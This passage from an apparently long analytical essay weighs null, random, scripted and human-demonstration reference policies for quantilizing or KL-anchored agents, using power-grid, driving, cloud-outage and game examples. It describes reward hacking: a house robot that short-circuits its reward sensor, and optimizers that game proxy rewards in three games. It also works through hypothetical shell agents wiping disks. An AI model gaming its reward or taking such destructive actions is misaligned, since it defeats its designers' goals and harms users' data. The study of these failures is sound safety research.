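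*Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2018) works through a cascading failure on a grid of four substations in an earlier simulator. Demand at one substation rises from 50 to 100 megawatts, and a generator raises its output to match, which pushes one line above its limit of 100 megawatts. The do-nothing agent does not intervene, so the line disconnects. Three more lines then overload and disconnect, and the whole grid loses power at the second step. Rewiring a single substation would have kept every line within its limit.

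Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, and Dwivedi, Paternain and Tajer (2024), in *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL*, ran a do-nothing agent on larger grids for weeks of simulated time:

| Study | Substations | Test scenarios | Maximum steps | Average steps, doing nothing | Average steps, best trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
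| Dmitruka and Freivalds | 14 | 100 | 6,048 | 1,584 (26%) | 4,728 (78%) |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | 36 | 32 | 8,062 | 4,734 (59%) | 7,587 (94%) |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | 118 | 34 | 8,062 | 4,372 (54%) | 6,096 (76%) |

On the 14-substation grid, the average run under the null policy lasted five and a half days. Only 26 of the 100 runs reached one week, and only 3 reached the full three weeks, compared with 59 for the best trained agent. Blackouts are easy to detect with a score, so selection could remove them if the reference sometimes avoided them. But the null policy produces the same run every time for a given pattern of demand, so in the 97 scenarios that ended early, there was no successful run to select.

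Doing nothing did even worse in other tests. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), the do-nothing agent lasted a median of 229 steps, or about 19 hours, on the test set of a 2022 competition, while the medians for four active agents ranged from 988 to 1,232 steps. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the do-nothing agent lasted for 18% of the possible steps on a 14-substation grid, and for 4.3% when a simulated opponent attacked the grid.

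These figures partly reflect how hard the designers made each test. In *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) set the line limits for the first competition so that some overloads would occur. That version had no line failures or maintenance, and overloads appeared about 3% of the time under the do-nothing agent, which they called "already robust most of the time". So the results don't measure how long a real grid would last without its operators. But they show that a policy can be harmless at almost every step and still end in a blackout because it doesn't act at the few steps that need action.

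Inaction is still a sensible default between those steps. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) describes it as usually advantageous unless a change promises a clear gain. The winners of the 2019 competition programmed their agent to do nothing while every line was below 80% of its limit. The competition also included scenarios in which overloads disappeared by themselves, to catch agents that overreact.

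The wrong action can be worse than none. On the 118-substation grid, Dwivedi and colleagues tested a simple rule that reconnected whichever line was expected to give the best immediate result. The rule did nothing in nearly 99% of critical situations, yet the grid lasted only 2,814 steps on average, about a third fewer than with no action at all.

### Acting at random

Unlike the null policy, a random policy gives every available action some probability, so there are successful runs for a quantilizer to select, although they may be extremely rare.

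On a power grid, acting at random can cause failure much sooner than doing nothing. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) tested an agent that picked uniformly from a list of switching actions. On a 14-substation grid with 209 actions, it lasted 1.6 steps on average, while the paper's own method lasted 2,017. On a 36-substation grid with 66,978 actions, it lasted 42.6 steps, against 1,391 for a standard trained agent. The studies of doing nothing used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but on 14 substations inaction lasted about 1,000 times as long as random action.

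If the chance of a blackout were the same at every step, an average of 42.6 steps before a blackout would put the chance of getting through a week (2,016 steps) below one in 10²⁰, so nobody could draw enough samples to find a successful run.

In a shell, how much harm a random policy does depends on what it chooses among. Random characters would mostly produce error messages, which are harmless and useless. But suppose an agent picks at random from 50 valid commands, one of which wipes the disk, and the cleanup takes five particular commands in order. The chance of picking those five in order is one in 312.5 million, and the chance of picking the destructive command at least once in five tries is 9.6%, so h/p is about 30 million. Each further command the task needs divides the success rate by 50 and slightly raises the harm rate.

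Random action does better in text games, where a writer has prepared the menu. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 such games with labels that mark which choices involve deception, theft, killing and other violations. They ran several agents on ten of the games, which they selected for their wide coverage of ethical problems. The oracle in their comparison could see the labels and used them to minimize violations. The last column below divides violations by points:

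| Agent | Game points | Violations (random agent = 100) | Violations per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 8.3 |
| Trained for reward only | 29.67 | 162 | 5.5 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.65 | 106 | 3.8 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 6.3 |

The harm results don't show how harmful random action is, because they express every agent's violations as a percentage of the random agent's. The random agent therefore scores exactly 100 in every row, from killing to trespassing, and would do so whether it killed one character per game or fifty. Random action may still be harmful even though the reward-trained agent committed 62% more violations and even the oracle committed only 18% fewer.

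The oracle's results suggest that the random agent did much avoidable harm. When set to avoid killing, an oracle killed only 30% as often as the random agent, and one set to avoid non-physical harm caused 16% as much of it. The figure of 82 for all violations is higher because it averages over oracles that each avoided one kind of violation and could commit the others.

The random agent also has the worst ratio of violations to points in the table. The agent trained with a penalty for harm earned more than twice as many points and committed about 6% more violations. Points aren't the same as completed tasks, and a lie in a story is not a serious harm, so these ratios can't be used as estimates of h/p. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a policy with no goals must be a good starting point because it isn't trying to do anything bad.

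### The best case for randomness

Random choice has a proven advantage in one setting. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in a small number of states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If it maximizes the reading, it will stay in the shower and never clean the house.

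Their alternative is a quantilizer that chooses among states. It wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, picks one at random, goes there and stays. The shower is on the list, but so are many states where the observed reward is correct.

The guarantee rests on the assumption that good states are common. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. Suppose that at most 0.1% of states have a corrupt reading, and set δ at 0.968. At least 3.2% of all states then make the list. Even if every corrupt state is among them, the chance of picking one is at most 0.1 divided by 3.2, or about 3.2%. Otherwise the agent gets at least 0.968 at every step. Its long-run average is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, which is within about 0.06 of the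 best possible. In general, if ε is the fraction of corrupt states, then

$$\text{average shortfall}\;\le\;1-\left(1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Under the same conditions, an agent that simply maximizes the observed reward can lose nearly everything.

Everitt and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with 25 squares, one of which gave a false reward of 1. With four goal squares that each gave a true reward of 0.9, the quantilizing agents earned an average true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on δ. A standard reward-maximizing agent spent nearly all its time on the false square and earned an average of 0.009. With only one goal square, the quantilizing agents' averages fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, so the method needs good states to outnumber corrupt ones.

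It also matters what the agent randomizes over. In another of their examples, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. Choosing an action at random almost always leads to the corrupt state, while choosing between the two states at random gives an even chance of reaching the good one. A random shell policy chooses among actions, so if most ways of freeing space are bad, it will usually pick a bad one.

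The proof needs two more assumptions, and real systems break both. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap. This assumption fails when the agent has a shell on a shared server. The agent has to visit every state before it chooses, and one of those states is an empty disk, from which it can't go back because the data is gone. In a world without traps, the agent loses only a limited amount of reward by visiting such a state, which makes no difference to an average over unlimited time.

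Everitt and colleagues also assume that every state has an action that keeps the agent where it is, which means doing nothing must always be safe. The best argument for random action therefore depends on the same condition as the argument for inaction. That condition fails for a moving car or a power grid with a line about to overload, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that agents outside toy problems rarely have this much control.

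They give a more general version that doesn't require the agent to stay put, but its guarantee can be much weaker, and they call it unsuitable for practical use. It still excludes environments where damage can be permanent, because it requires every policy's long-run behavior to be the same wherever it starts. A server whose data can be permanently wiped doesn't meet this requirement, because a careful policy preserves data that is intact when it starts but can't restore data that has already been wiped.

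In a simulator, a designer can remove the traps by resetting the system after each failure, which makes random action useful for learning. Dwivedi and colleagues trained one agent by letting it try random switching actions on the simulated 36-substation grid. Random switching caused blackouts so quickly that the agent went through 1,850 scenarios in 14 hours, compared with 504 for an agent that used the physics of the grid to guide its exploration. After training, the agent that had explored at random kept the grid running for 5,929 steps on average, 25% longer than doing nothing.

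## Can a hand-written script serve as the reference?

In nearly all its runs, a random policy issues commands that nobody would choose for the job. A programmer who knows the job chooses a script's commands in advance. Maintenance scripts delete old files or compress logs at set times. Rule-based controllers read a few measurements and respond in a fixed way, as a thermostat does. Expert systems use larger sets of if-then rules that engineers collected from experienced operators. People can read any of these line by line before it runs, but they can't usefully read a neural network's weights that way.

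### Why a script can be nearly harmless

Suppose a script on the shared server deletes files from the temporary directory if nobody has opened them for thirty days. A reviewer can list everything it might remove, because it deletes only those files. Most destructive commands are outside the script's support, meaning it has zero probability of running them. For example, it won't change or delete the database however full the disk gets, because no line of the script refers to the database.

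The remaining risk comes mainly from conditions that the author took for granted, for example that nobody keeps the only copy of anything in the temporary directory. If o is the share of runs in which some such condition fails, the script's harm rate is

$$h=(1-o)\,h_{\text{in}}+o\,h_{\text{out}}$$

where h_in and h_out are the harm rates inside and outside those conditions. To use invented numbers again, let h_in be one in a million, o one in 1,000 and h_out one in 100. Then h is about 1.1 in 100,000, and about nine tenths of it comes from the one run in 1,000 where a condition fails. Tests on ordinary servers would measure h_in and miss most of the harm.

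### Coverage

The cautious script in the earlier example clears the disk in 20% of runs on average. How much selection can improve on that depends on how the successes are spread over servers. If the script succeeds on server x with probability p_x, and a program keeps the best of N runs, the average success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[1-(1-p_x)^N\right]$$

Three scripts with the same 20% average give very different results:

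| Runs to choose from | Succeeds 20% of the time on every server | Succeeds 40% of the time on half the servers | Always succeeds on a fifth of the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

As N grows, the success rate approaches the script's coverage, which is the share of servers on which it ever succeeds. A deterministic script does the same thing every time in the same situation, so it belongs in the last column, and selection doesn't raise its success rate.

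One remedy is to run the script first and give the servers it doesn't fix to another policy. If the human imitation from the earlier example takes over whenever the disk is still full, the success rate rises from 60% with the imitation alone to 68%, and the harm rate falls from 6 to 4.9 in 10,000. These figures assume that the imitation does as well on the leftover servers as on the others, but the leftover ones are probably harder. Nearly all the remaining harm comes from the imitation, so making the script safer would barely change the total.

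### Support

A deterministic script also breaks the KL penalty. If an agent gives even 1% probability to a command that the script never issues, the divergence is infinite, so the agent can only copy the script, however small β is. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy has the same problem.

The obvious fix is to add noise so that every command has a nonzero probability. Suppose the script issues five commands, and at each step the noisy version has a 1% chance of picking at random from the 50 commands in the earlier example, one of which wipes the disk. The probability of a wipe is then 0.02% per step and about 0.1% per run, 100 times the harm rate of the original script.

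Adding noise to the script helps little. On a server where the script fails unless one particular replacement is made at one step, the noisy script makes that replacement and gets everything else right about once in 5,200 runs. The ratio h/p is then about 5, so selecting hard enough to make success nearly certain leaves no guarantee against harm. If the server needs two replacements, the ratio is about 26,000.

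A KL penalty doesn't separate the useful replacement from the wipe either. Switching to either command at one step adds about 8.5 nats (the natural logarithm of 5,000) of KL divergence, so both are penalized equally, and the wipe scores higher because it frees more space.

It is safer to randomize only over choices that someone has checked, such as an age limit between 20 and 60 days for old files. But then the agent can do only what the script's author thought to list. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), an agent that could choose among 133 switching actions on a power grid finished every test run, while the same agent restricted to nine actions from an expert-curated list finished 19%. When a simulated opponent disconnected lines, the restricted agent did slightly better, surviving 9.9% of the steps against 9.0%.

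### Rule-based agents on a power grid

The agent in that experiment is a simple program called a greedy agent, with no learned components. It does nothing until some line reaches 95% of its limit. It then simulates every available switching action one step ahead and takes the one after which the most heavily loaded line has the lowest load. It also reconnects any disconnected line if this helps in simulation.

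Van der Sar and colleagues compared it with learned agents on a 14-substation grid, in the same simulator that other researchers used for the do-nothing tests:

| Agent | Runs completed | Steps survived | Steps survived under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Greedy simulation | 100% | 100% | 9.0% |
| Learned, standard settings | 78.6% | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| Learned, best settings combined | 94.0% | 96.9% | 8.6% |

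The agents in the last row were each tuned and trained for a single test. None completed a run under attack. According to the survey, the opponent may have been unreasonably strong, because this grid is almost impossible to operate once certain lines are lost.

The greedy agent did well partly because it could try its actions in the same software that then ran the grid, whereas real operators have only an approximate model. The greedy agent was also slow, taking about 370 milliseconds per decision compared with 2 for the learned agent. Even if each action took no longer to check on a 36-substation grid, checking all of that grid's roughly 70,000 switching actions would take more than three minutes of each five-minute step.

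Programs without learning have still placed well in the grid competitions by searching shorter lists of actions. One came second in 2021 by simulating 208 actions whenever the grid was in danger. Another team came second in 2022 with a similar search. It had also tried learned agents but could not make them do better than the search.

Fixed rules did worse when they depended on their writers anticipating what would happen. *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) tested a set of expert rules on 24 week-long scenarios that the competition organizers kept hidden, using a grid with 36 substations and simulated attacks. The rules scored 22.5, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0, and kept the grid running to the end in 6 scenarios. The paper's own agent, which combines rules with a learned policy, scored 61.5 and kept the grid running to the end in 16. If the rules always give the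 same response to the same situation, their coverage here is a quarter.

On another set of scenarios, which had no attacks, the expert rules scored 50.1, the same as doing nothing, and the combined agent scored 96.4. But coverage doesn't simply grow with average skill. In one August scenario from a third set, the expert rules were the only agent to survive.

Some rules are useful for a narrow purpose. The rule that reconnects lines made almost no difference in the survey's tests without attacks, because lines seldom disconnected. In tests with attacks, it roughly doubled how long a learned agent lasted, from 2.4% of the steps to 4.7%.

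### Hybrids that wait for trouble

Most of the successful grid agents are hybrids, in which a script controls when a learned policy can act. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes a baseline agent that reconnects whatever lines it can, then does nothing as long as the most heavily loaded line stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, a neural network adjusts renewable generators and batteries. A threshold of 99% of a line's limit worked best in their tests, and the hybrid scored much better than its rules alone or doing nothing.

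The threshold can matter more than the training. Van der Sar and colleagues took agents trained with a threshold of 95% and changed only the load at which they were allowed to act:

| Load at which the agent may act | Runs completed | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| 90% | 42.4% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 78.6% | 87.3% |
| 99% | 91.6% | 95.8% |

With an 80% threshold, the agents did slightly worse than a policy of doing nothing, which survived 20.9% of the steps. The same agents completed more than 90% of runs when the script held them back until a line was almost full. These runs had no attacks, but a 99% threshold also worked best for most of the agents that faced attacks.

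This arrangement anchors the agent only below the threshold, where it must copy the null policy exactly and so can do no harm by acting. Above the threshold the script no longer applies, so nothing keeps the agent close to a trusted policy in the situations where a wrong move is most likely to cause a blackout. The hybrid reduces the number of risky decisions the agent makes, but it doesn't make the remaining ones safer.

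Serré and colleagues added a rule for those situations too. Their trained agents tended to change many generators at once, which often ended the run early, so the rule limits the size of each change. The organizers of the 2021 competition instead gave agents credit for warning a human operator in good time before a failure.

### A driverless car that pulled over

Driverless cars have a scripted fallback for situations they can't handle. The car comes to a stable stop, out of traffic if possible, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term overstates the requirement, since the industry definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

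On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. Koopman reconstructed what happened next, using two investigations done for Cruise by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car braked late, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to pull over one twentieth of a second later.

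The woman was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping against her legs, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. She survived with severe injuries.

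Exponent found no failure of hardware or software in the usual sense. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent's report found that the car had incorrectly determined where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and the car's own position. The car had classified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane is reasonable after a light knock on the side, but the pull-over rule ran when its conditions weren't met because its inputs wrongly indicated that they were. Reading the rule line by line would not have revealed this mistake in the inputs.

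But the rule was also badly designed. It let the car move after a collision without first checking that nobody was underneath or waiting a few seconds for a person to look. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known that something had been hit and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise later treated the behavior as a defect, and wrote in its recall notice, quoted by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, that the car might pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

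Staying stopped isn't always safe either. Cruise's cars had already drawn complaints for stopping in traffic and obstructing emergency crews, and Koopman suspects these complaints encouraged the quick pull-over. He recommends a short wait for remote help after any collision, even if the car blocks the road.

The accident was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. But the fallback's harm rate should be calculated from the number of times a car pulled over after a collision, which must be far smaller than the number of miles. A script that rarely runs can have a high harm rate per use and still go years without causing harm.

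### An outage caused by ordinary automation

Scripts that run constantly can fail too. On October 19, 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that many other programs depend on, became unreachable in the largest region of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to two conventional programs that maintain the service's entries in DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, writes lists of addresses. The other, the Enactor, runs as three independent copies that put the latest list into effect.

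An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the one in use. That night, the steps went wrong in this order:

1. One Enactor passed the check, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor began its routine cleanup, which deletes lists that are much older than the one it has just applied.
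4. The delayed Enactor finally wrote its old list over the new one. Its check was out of date by then.
5. The cleanup deleted the old list, which was now the one in use, and with it every address for the service.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the directory after about two and a half hours, but other services took until the following afternoon to recover.

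AWS calls this a latent defect, so the script was wrong. Its single check was adequate only when updates finished quickly, but they normally did, so the defect normally did no harm. Each part of the script also looks sensible when read alone, since deleting obsolete lists is good practice. To find the defect, a reviewer would have had to imagine two copies running at very different speeds.

Other automation then made the recovery harder. A program that checks servers' health began testing new ones before their network settings had arrived. It repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back, until engineers switched off part of the automation. AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic over servers, can remove in this way. This limit resembles the one on each change in the grid hybrid, and it works even when nobody has foreseen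 the mistake.

The scripts in both accidents did check their conditions. Cruise's software misidentified the type of collision, and the Enactor acted too late on a correct result. If a check catches a share d of the runs outside a script's conditions, the second term of the harm formula becomes o(1 − d)h_out. In the invented example, a check that catches 90% of these runs would cut the harm rate from 1.1 in 100,000 to about 2 in a million, but designers can measure d only for failures they have thought of.

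Large outages are still rare. AWS lists seven major events from all causes between August 2019 and October 2025. A program that ran once a minute and caused one outage in six years would have a harm rate of about one in three million per run, which meets the earlier limit of one in a million. But that limit assumed 10,000 tasks a year, and this program would run more than 500,000 times a year, so it would have roughly a one-in-six chance of causing an outage each year.

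The rate also doesn't measure the size of the damage, which grows with the number of systems that depend on the script. Copies of a script share its defects, so failures on different servers aren't independent, contrary to the assumption in the calculation for many tasks. After the outage, AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until its engineers could fix them, although only one region had failed.

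## Can human demonstrations serve as the reference?

Human demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the job, can capture the caution people show when they meet a danger nobody planned for. A script can't respond to a danger its author didn't write a check for, but an administrator who clears a disk by hand may stop at an unfamiliar folder just because its name looks important.

Recorded demonstrations aren't much use as a policy by themselves, because replaying yesterday's keystrokes on today's server would delete the wrong files or none. Designers therefore train a model on the recordings, which introduces new errors. But even a perfect copy would do as much harm as the people it copies, so it matters how often those people succeed and how often they do damage.

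### How people record demonstrations

*AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that judge whether an agent has done its task, uses a typical method for collecting computer-use demonstrations. Professional annotators designed tasks and carried them out on Windows, macOS or Ubuntu, without help from AI. One program saved each action with screenshots, and another recorded the screen. The 850 recordings total 166 hours of video, or about 12 minutes each on average. They took more than 1,960 hours of work, or at least 2.3 hours per recording on average.

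To demonstrate a task to a robot, an operator usually steers it by remote control or guides its arm by hand, while a computer logs the camera images, joint positions and commands. For driving, a car with extra sensors logs its surroundings and the driver's steering and braking. Driving data costs less to collect because people are making the trips anyway and nobody has to invent tasks for them.

### What the recordings leave out

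A log of actions doesn't record what a person does by looking. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests single elements of a computer interface, such as one menu or one slider. Three people completed all 278 tasks in a sample from the benchmark, but for 13 to 20 tasks per person the log contained no counted actions, because the person only had to hover the pointer over something. Similarly, if an administrator reads the owner's name on a folder and decides to leave the folder alone, the log records neither the reading nor the decision.

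This may partly explain why some tasks that are easy for people are hard for agents. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, 44.4% of the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour were hard for agents, mainly because of the perception and interaction they required.

Emergencies are missing simply because they are rare. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and 0.21 that cause serious injury or death. A million miles of recorded human driving would therefore include about four injury crashes and have an 81% chance of including no serious one. Similarly, if a server's disk fills up in some dangerous way once in 10,000 jobs, a set of 850 recordings has a 92% chance of containing no example.

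Recordings also give a model few examples of recovering from mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder, because skilled people seldom make them and collectors often keep only the runs that succeeded. People recording on a disposable machine have little reason to take precautions such as checking the backups first, and these are a large part of what a designer wants from a human reference.

Some tasks are impossible for people to demonstrate. On the 36-substation power grid described earlier, an operator has five minutes to choose among roughly 70,000 switching actions, which is too little time for anyone to search through them all.

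Finally, a set of recordings is usually too small to show that the people in it are safe. If n independent recordings contain no serious harm, the most that anyone can conclude with 95% confidence is that

$$h\lesssim\frac{3}{n}$$

For 850 clean recordings, the limit is 35 in 10,000. Showing that h is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean recordings, which at 2.3 hours each is about 35 years of full-time work for one person. Records of ordinary work are a more practical source for h, as long as someone logs both the accidents and the jobs that went well.

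### Quantilizing human play in three games

Carey tested how well quantilizers work with real demonstrations in three simulated games where the proxy reward differed from the true reward. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should hop forward without falling. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, a player can score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey assumed that the designer didn't want this.

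| Game | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the pure optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | −1 for each step before the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance traveled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball |

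Carey recorded the Mountain Car runs by playing the game and took the pinball games from a public dataset. For Hopper, Carey and a student volunteer controlled the robot's three joints with six keys. The reported total is 3,835 runs, though the two players' separate counts add up to 3,735. They finished in about four hours, or less than four seconds per run, so the recordings include a lot of clumsy play.

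The experiment then had three steps for each game:

1. Rank the recorded runs by proxy reward.
2. Keep the top fraction q, with q set at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01.
3. Train a neural network to predict the player's action in each situation, using only the runs that were kept.

Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator, which was a network trained on all the recordings, and an optimizer, which was a standard learning agent that maximized the proxy reward. In all three games, the optimizer got a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers got a higher true reward than the optimizer.

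Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer was much better than imitation with q at 0.01, but gained little with larger values of q. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, it did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's abstract overstates these results when it says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, because imitation was one of the baselines.

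The theory had predicted a different pattern. Of the three games, only pinball met the conditions for Carey's guarantee, because the unmeasured part of its reward could only be a penalty. But the guarantee rules out a bad outcome without ensuring an improvement, and it applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's networks learned from a limited sample and only approximated the policy they were supposed to copy.

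Sample size probably mattered a lot. Keeping the top 1% leaves about 38 runs in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in pinball. Four games give a network very little to learn pinball from, and Carey found no clear relation between q and the proxy reward in that game. A small sample also gives a single bad run more weight. If one of the 380 pinball games contained hidden harm and scored in the top four, it would make up a quarter of the training data at q = 0.01.

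Another advantage of Hopper was that human runs with more forward lean also tended to hop well, so the runs with the highest proxy reward were also better by the true measure. The Mountain Car proxy rewards the car for every moment it spends on the right, so it probably favored runs that lingered there. A designer can check for this problem before quantilizing if people can judge the true quality of even a sample of the recordings. If the high-scoring recordings aren't actually better, plain imitation is the safer choice.

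### How often people succeed

People do not complete every computer task they attempt. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people completed 72.36% of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They completed about 85% of the shortest group of tasks and 50% of the longest. The best AI model at the time completed 12.24% overall. By July 2026, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), leading agents scored above 85% on a revised version of OSWorld.

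*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test with longer tasks on more kinds of device. Its 300 tasks cover Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and some involve both a desktop computer and a phone. A program checks the files and records at the end, so a document that looks right on screen but was never saved counts as a failure. People needed 68 steps on average and completed 77.3% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5%.

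A figure like that probably comes less from slips with the mouse than from people forgetting a requirement or losing track of what they have already done during a long task. Slips could produce it, since people would finish about 76% of tasks if each of 68 steps had a 0.4% chance of going wrong for good. But at that rate, the three annotators in *ComponentBench* should have failed about six or seven of their 834 attempts at tasks with a median of two steps, and they failed none.

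The scoring is also imperfect. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 agent runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them, the checking program had rejected a valid result, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. If checkers rejected valid human work equally often in the tests by Shen and colleagues, the human success rate would be about 80%.

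With p near 0.8, a human reference needs very little selection. By the h ≤ pH rule, near-certain success with harm in at most 10 of every 100,000 tasks requires demonstrators who do harm in no more than about 8 of every 100,000, which is only slightly stricter. As with scripts, selection can't help on a task that nobody ever completes.

On some tasks, people are no longer the more capable reference. In tests by Shen and colleagues, all three leading models did better than people on Linux, which most servers run, but people were ahead by more than 25 percentage points on iOS and macOS. People also still had an advantage on very long tasks in mid-2026. The best agent then finished 20.6% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. For an agent on a Linux server, the main reason to stay close to human behavior would be safety.

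### How often people do harm

These benchmarks do not measure the human harm rate. Xie and colleagues ran their tasks inside virtual machines, which can be reset, so that nobody could do permanent damage. Their checking programs test only for the intended result, so a participant who gives up and one who erases an important file both get a zero.

Trusted people do cause serious harm by accident. On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was repairing the standby copy of its main database. The engineer meant to empty a data directory on the standby server but ran the command on the main server. According to GitLab's postmortem, the engineer noticed within a second or two, but by then almost all of the roughly 300 gigabytes were gone. The regular backups had been failing unnoticed. GitLab restored a copy that was about six hours old and lost the database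 changes made since.

The command was correct for the job and would have been harmless on the other server. A recording of a successful repair would contain the same command, so an agent that learned from it would also have to learn to check which server it was on.

We can't calculate a harm rate from GitLab's accident because nobody counted how often engineers did similar work safely. The rate could be one in 1,000 such repairs or one in 100,000. The human imitation in the earlier invented example would seem fairly careful compared with the first rate but reckless compared with the second.

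Industry surveys of outages usually report what share of outages involved human error, but a designer needs to know what share of human jobs ended in an outage. People could cause most of a company's outages and still have a tiny harm rate, because they do most of its risky work.

### Human drivers as a reference

Driving has much better data, because governments record both crashes and miles. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on city streets in the same areas, and weights the human figures toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026.

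| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

At the human rates, a million five-mile trips would involve about 19 injury crashes and one serious crash. Nearly every trip reaches its destination, so p is close to one. Measured by serious injuries, ordinary human driving therefore has a ratio h/p of around one in a million, the limit worked out earlier for a company that performs 10,000 tasks a year. That ratio would be too high for a large fleet. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, and if each were five miles long, human drivers would have about 27 serious crashes in a year of those rides.

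These rates count every crash a vehicle was involved in, whoever caused it, so they overstate the harm drivers cause. They also include all drivers, even drunk and sleepy ones, whom no designer would choose as a trusted reference. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but it can't give a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. So even in the sector with the best data, the harm rate of careful people is unknown.

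People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human crash figure in its comparison to account for them. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its cars haven't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The reduction also varies by type of crash, from 97% for single-vehicle injury crashes to 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

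In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently analyzed crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall difference ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

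Humans can be much more harmful than a machine doing the same job. Sensors can detect crashes, so designers can include them in the score, and selection then makes crashes rarer than under the reference.

Waymo's crash figures don't measure how closely its software follows human driving, so they aren't evidence that anchoring produced the improvement. They do show how anchoring too tightly could make a car less safe. A KL penalty discourages departures from human driving, including braking earlier than people usually do. A strong enough penalty would therefore raise the crash rate of a car that could have had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles toward the human rate of 3.77.

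### The freeway ban

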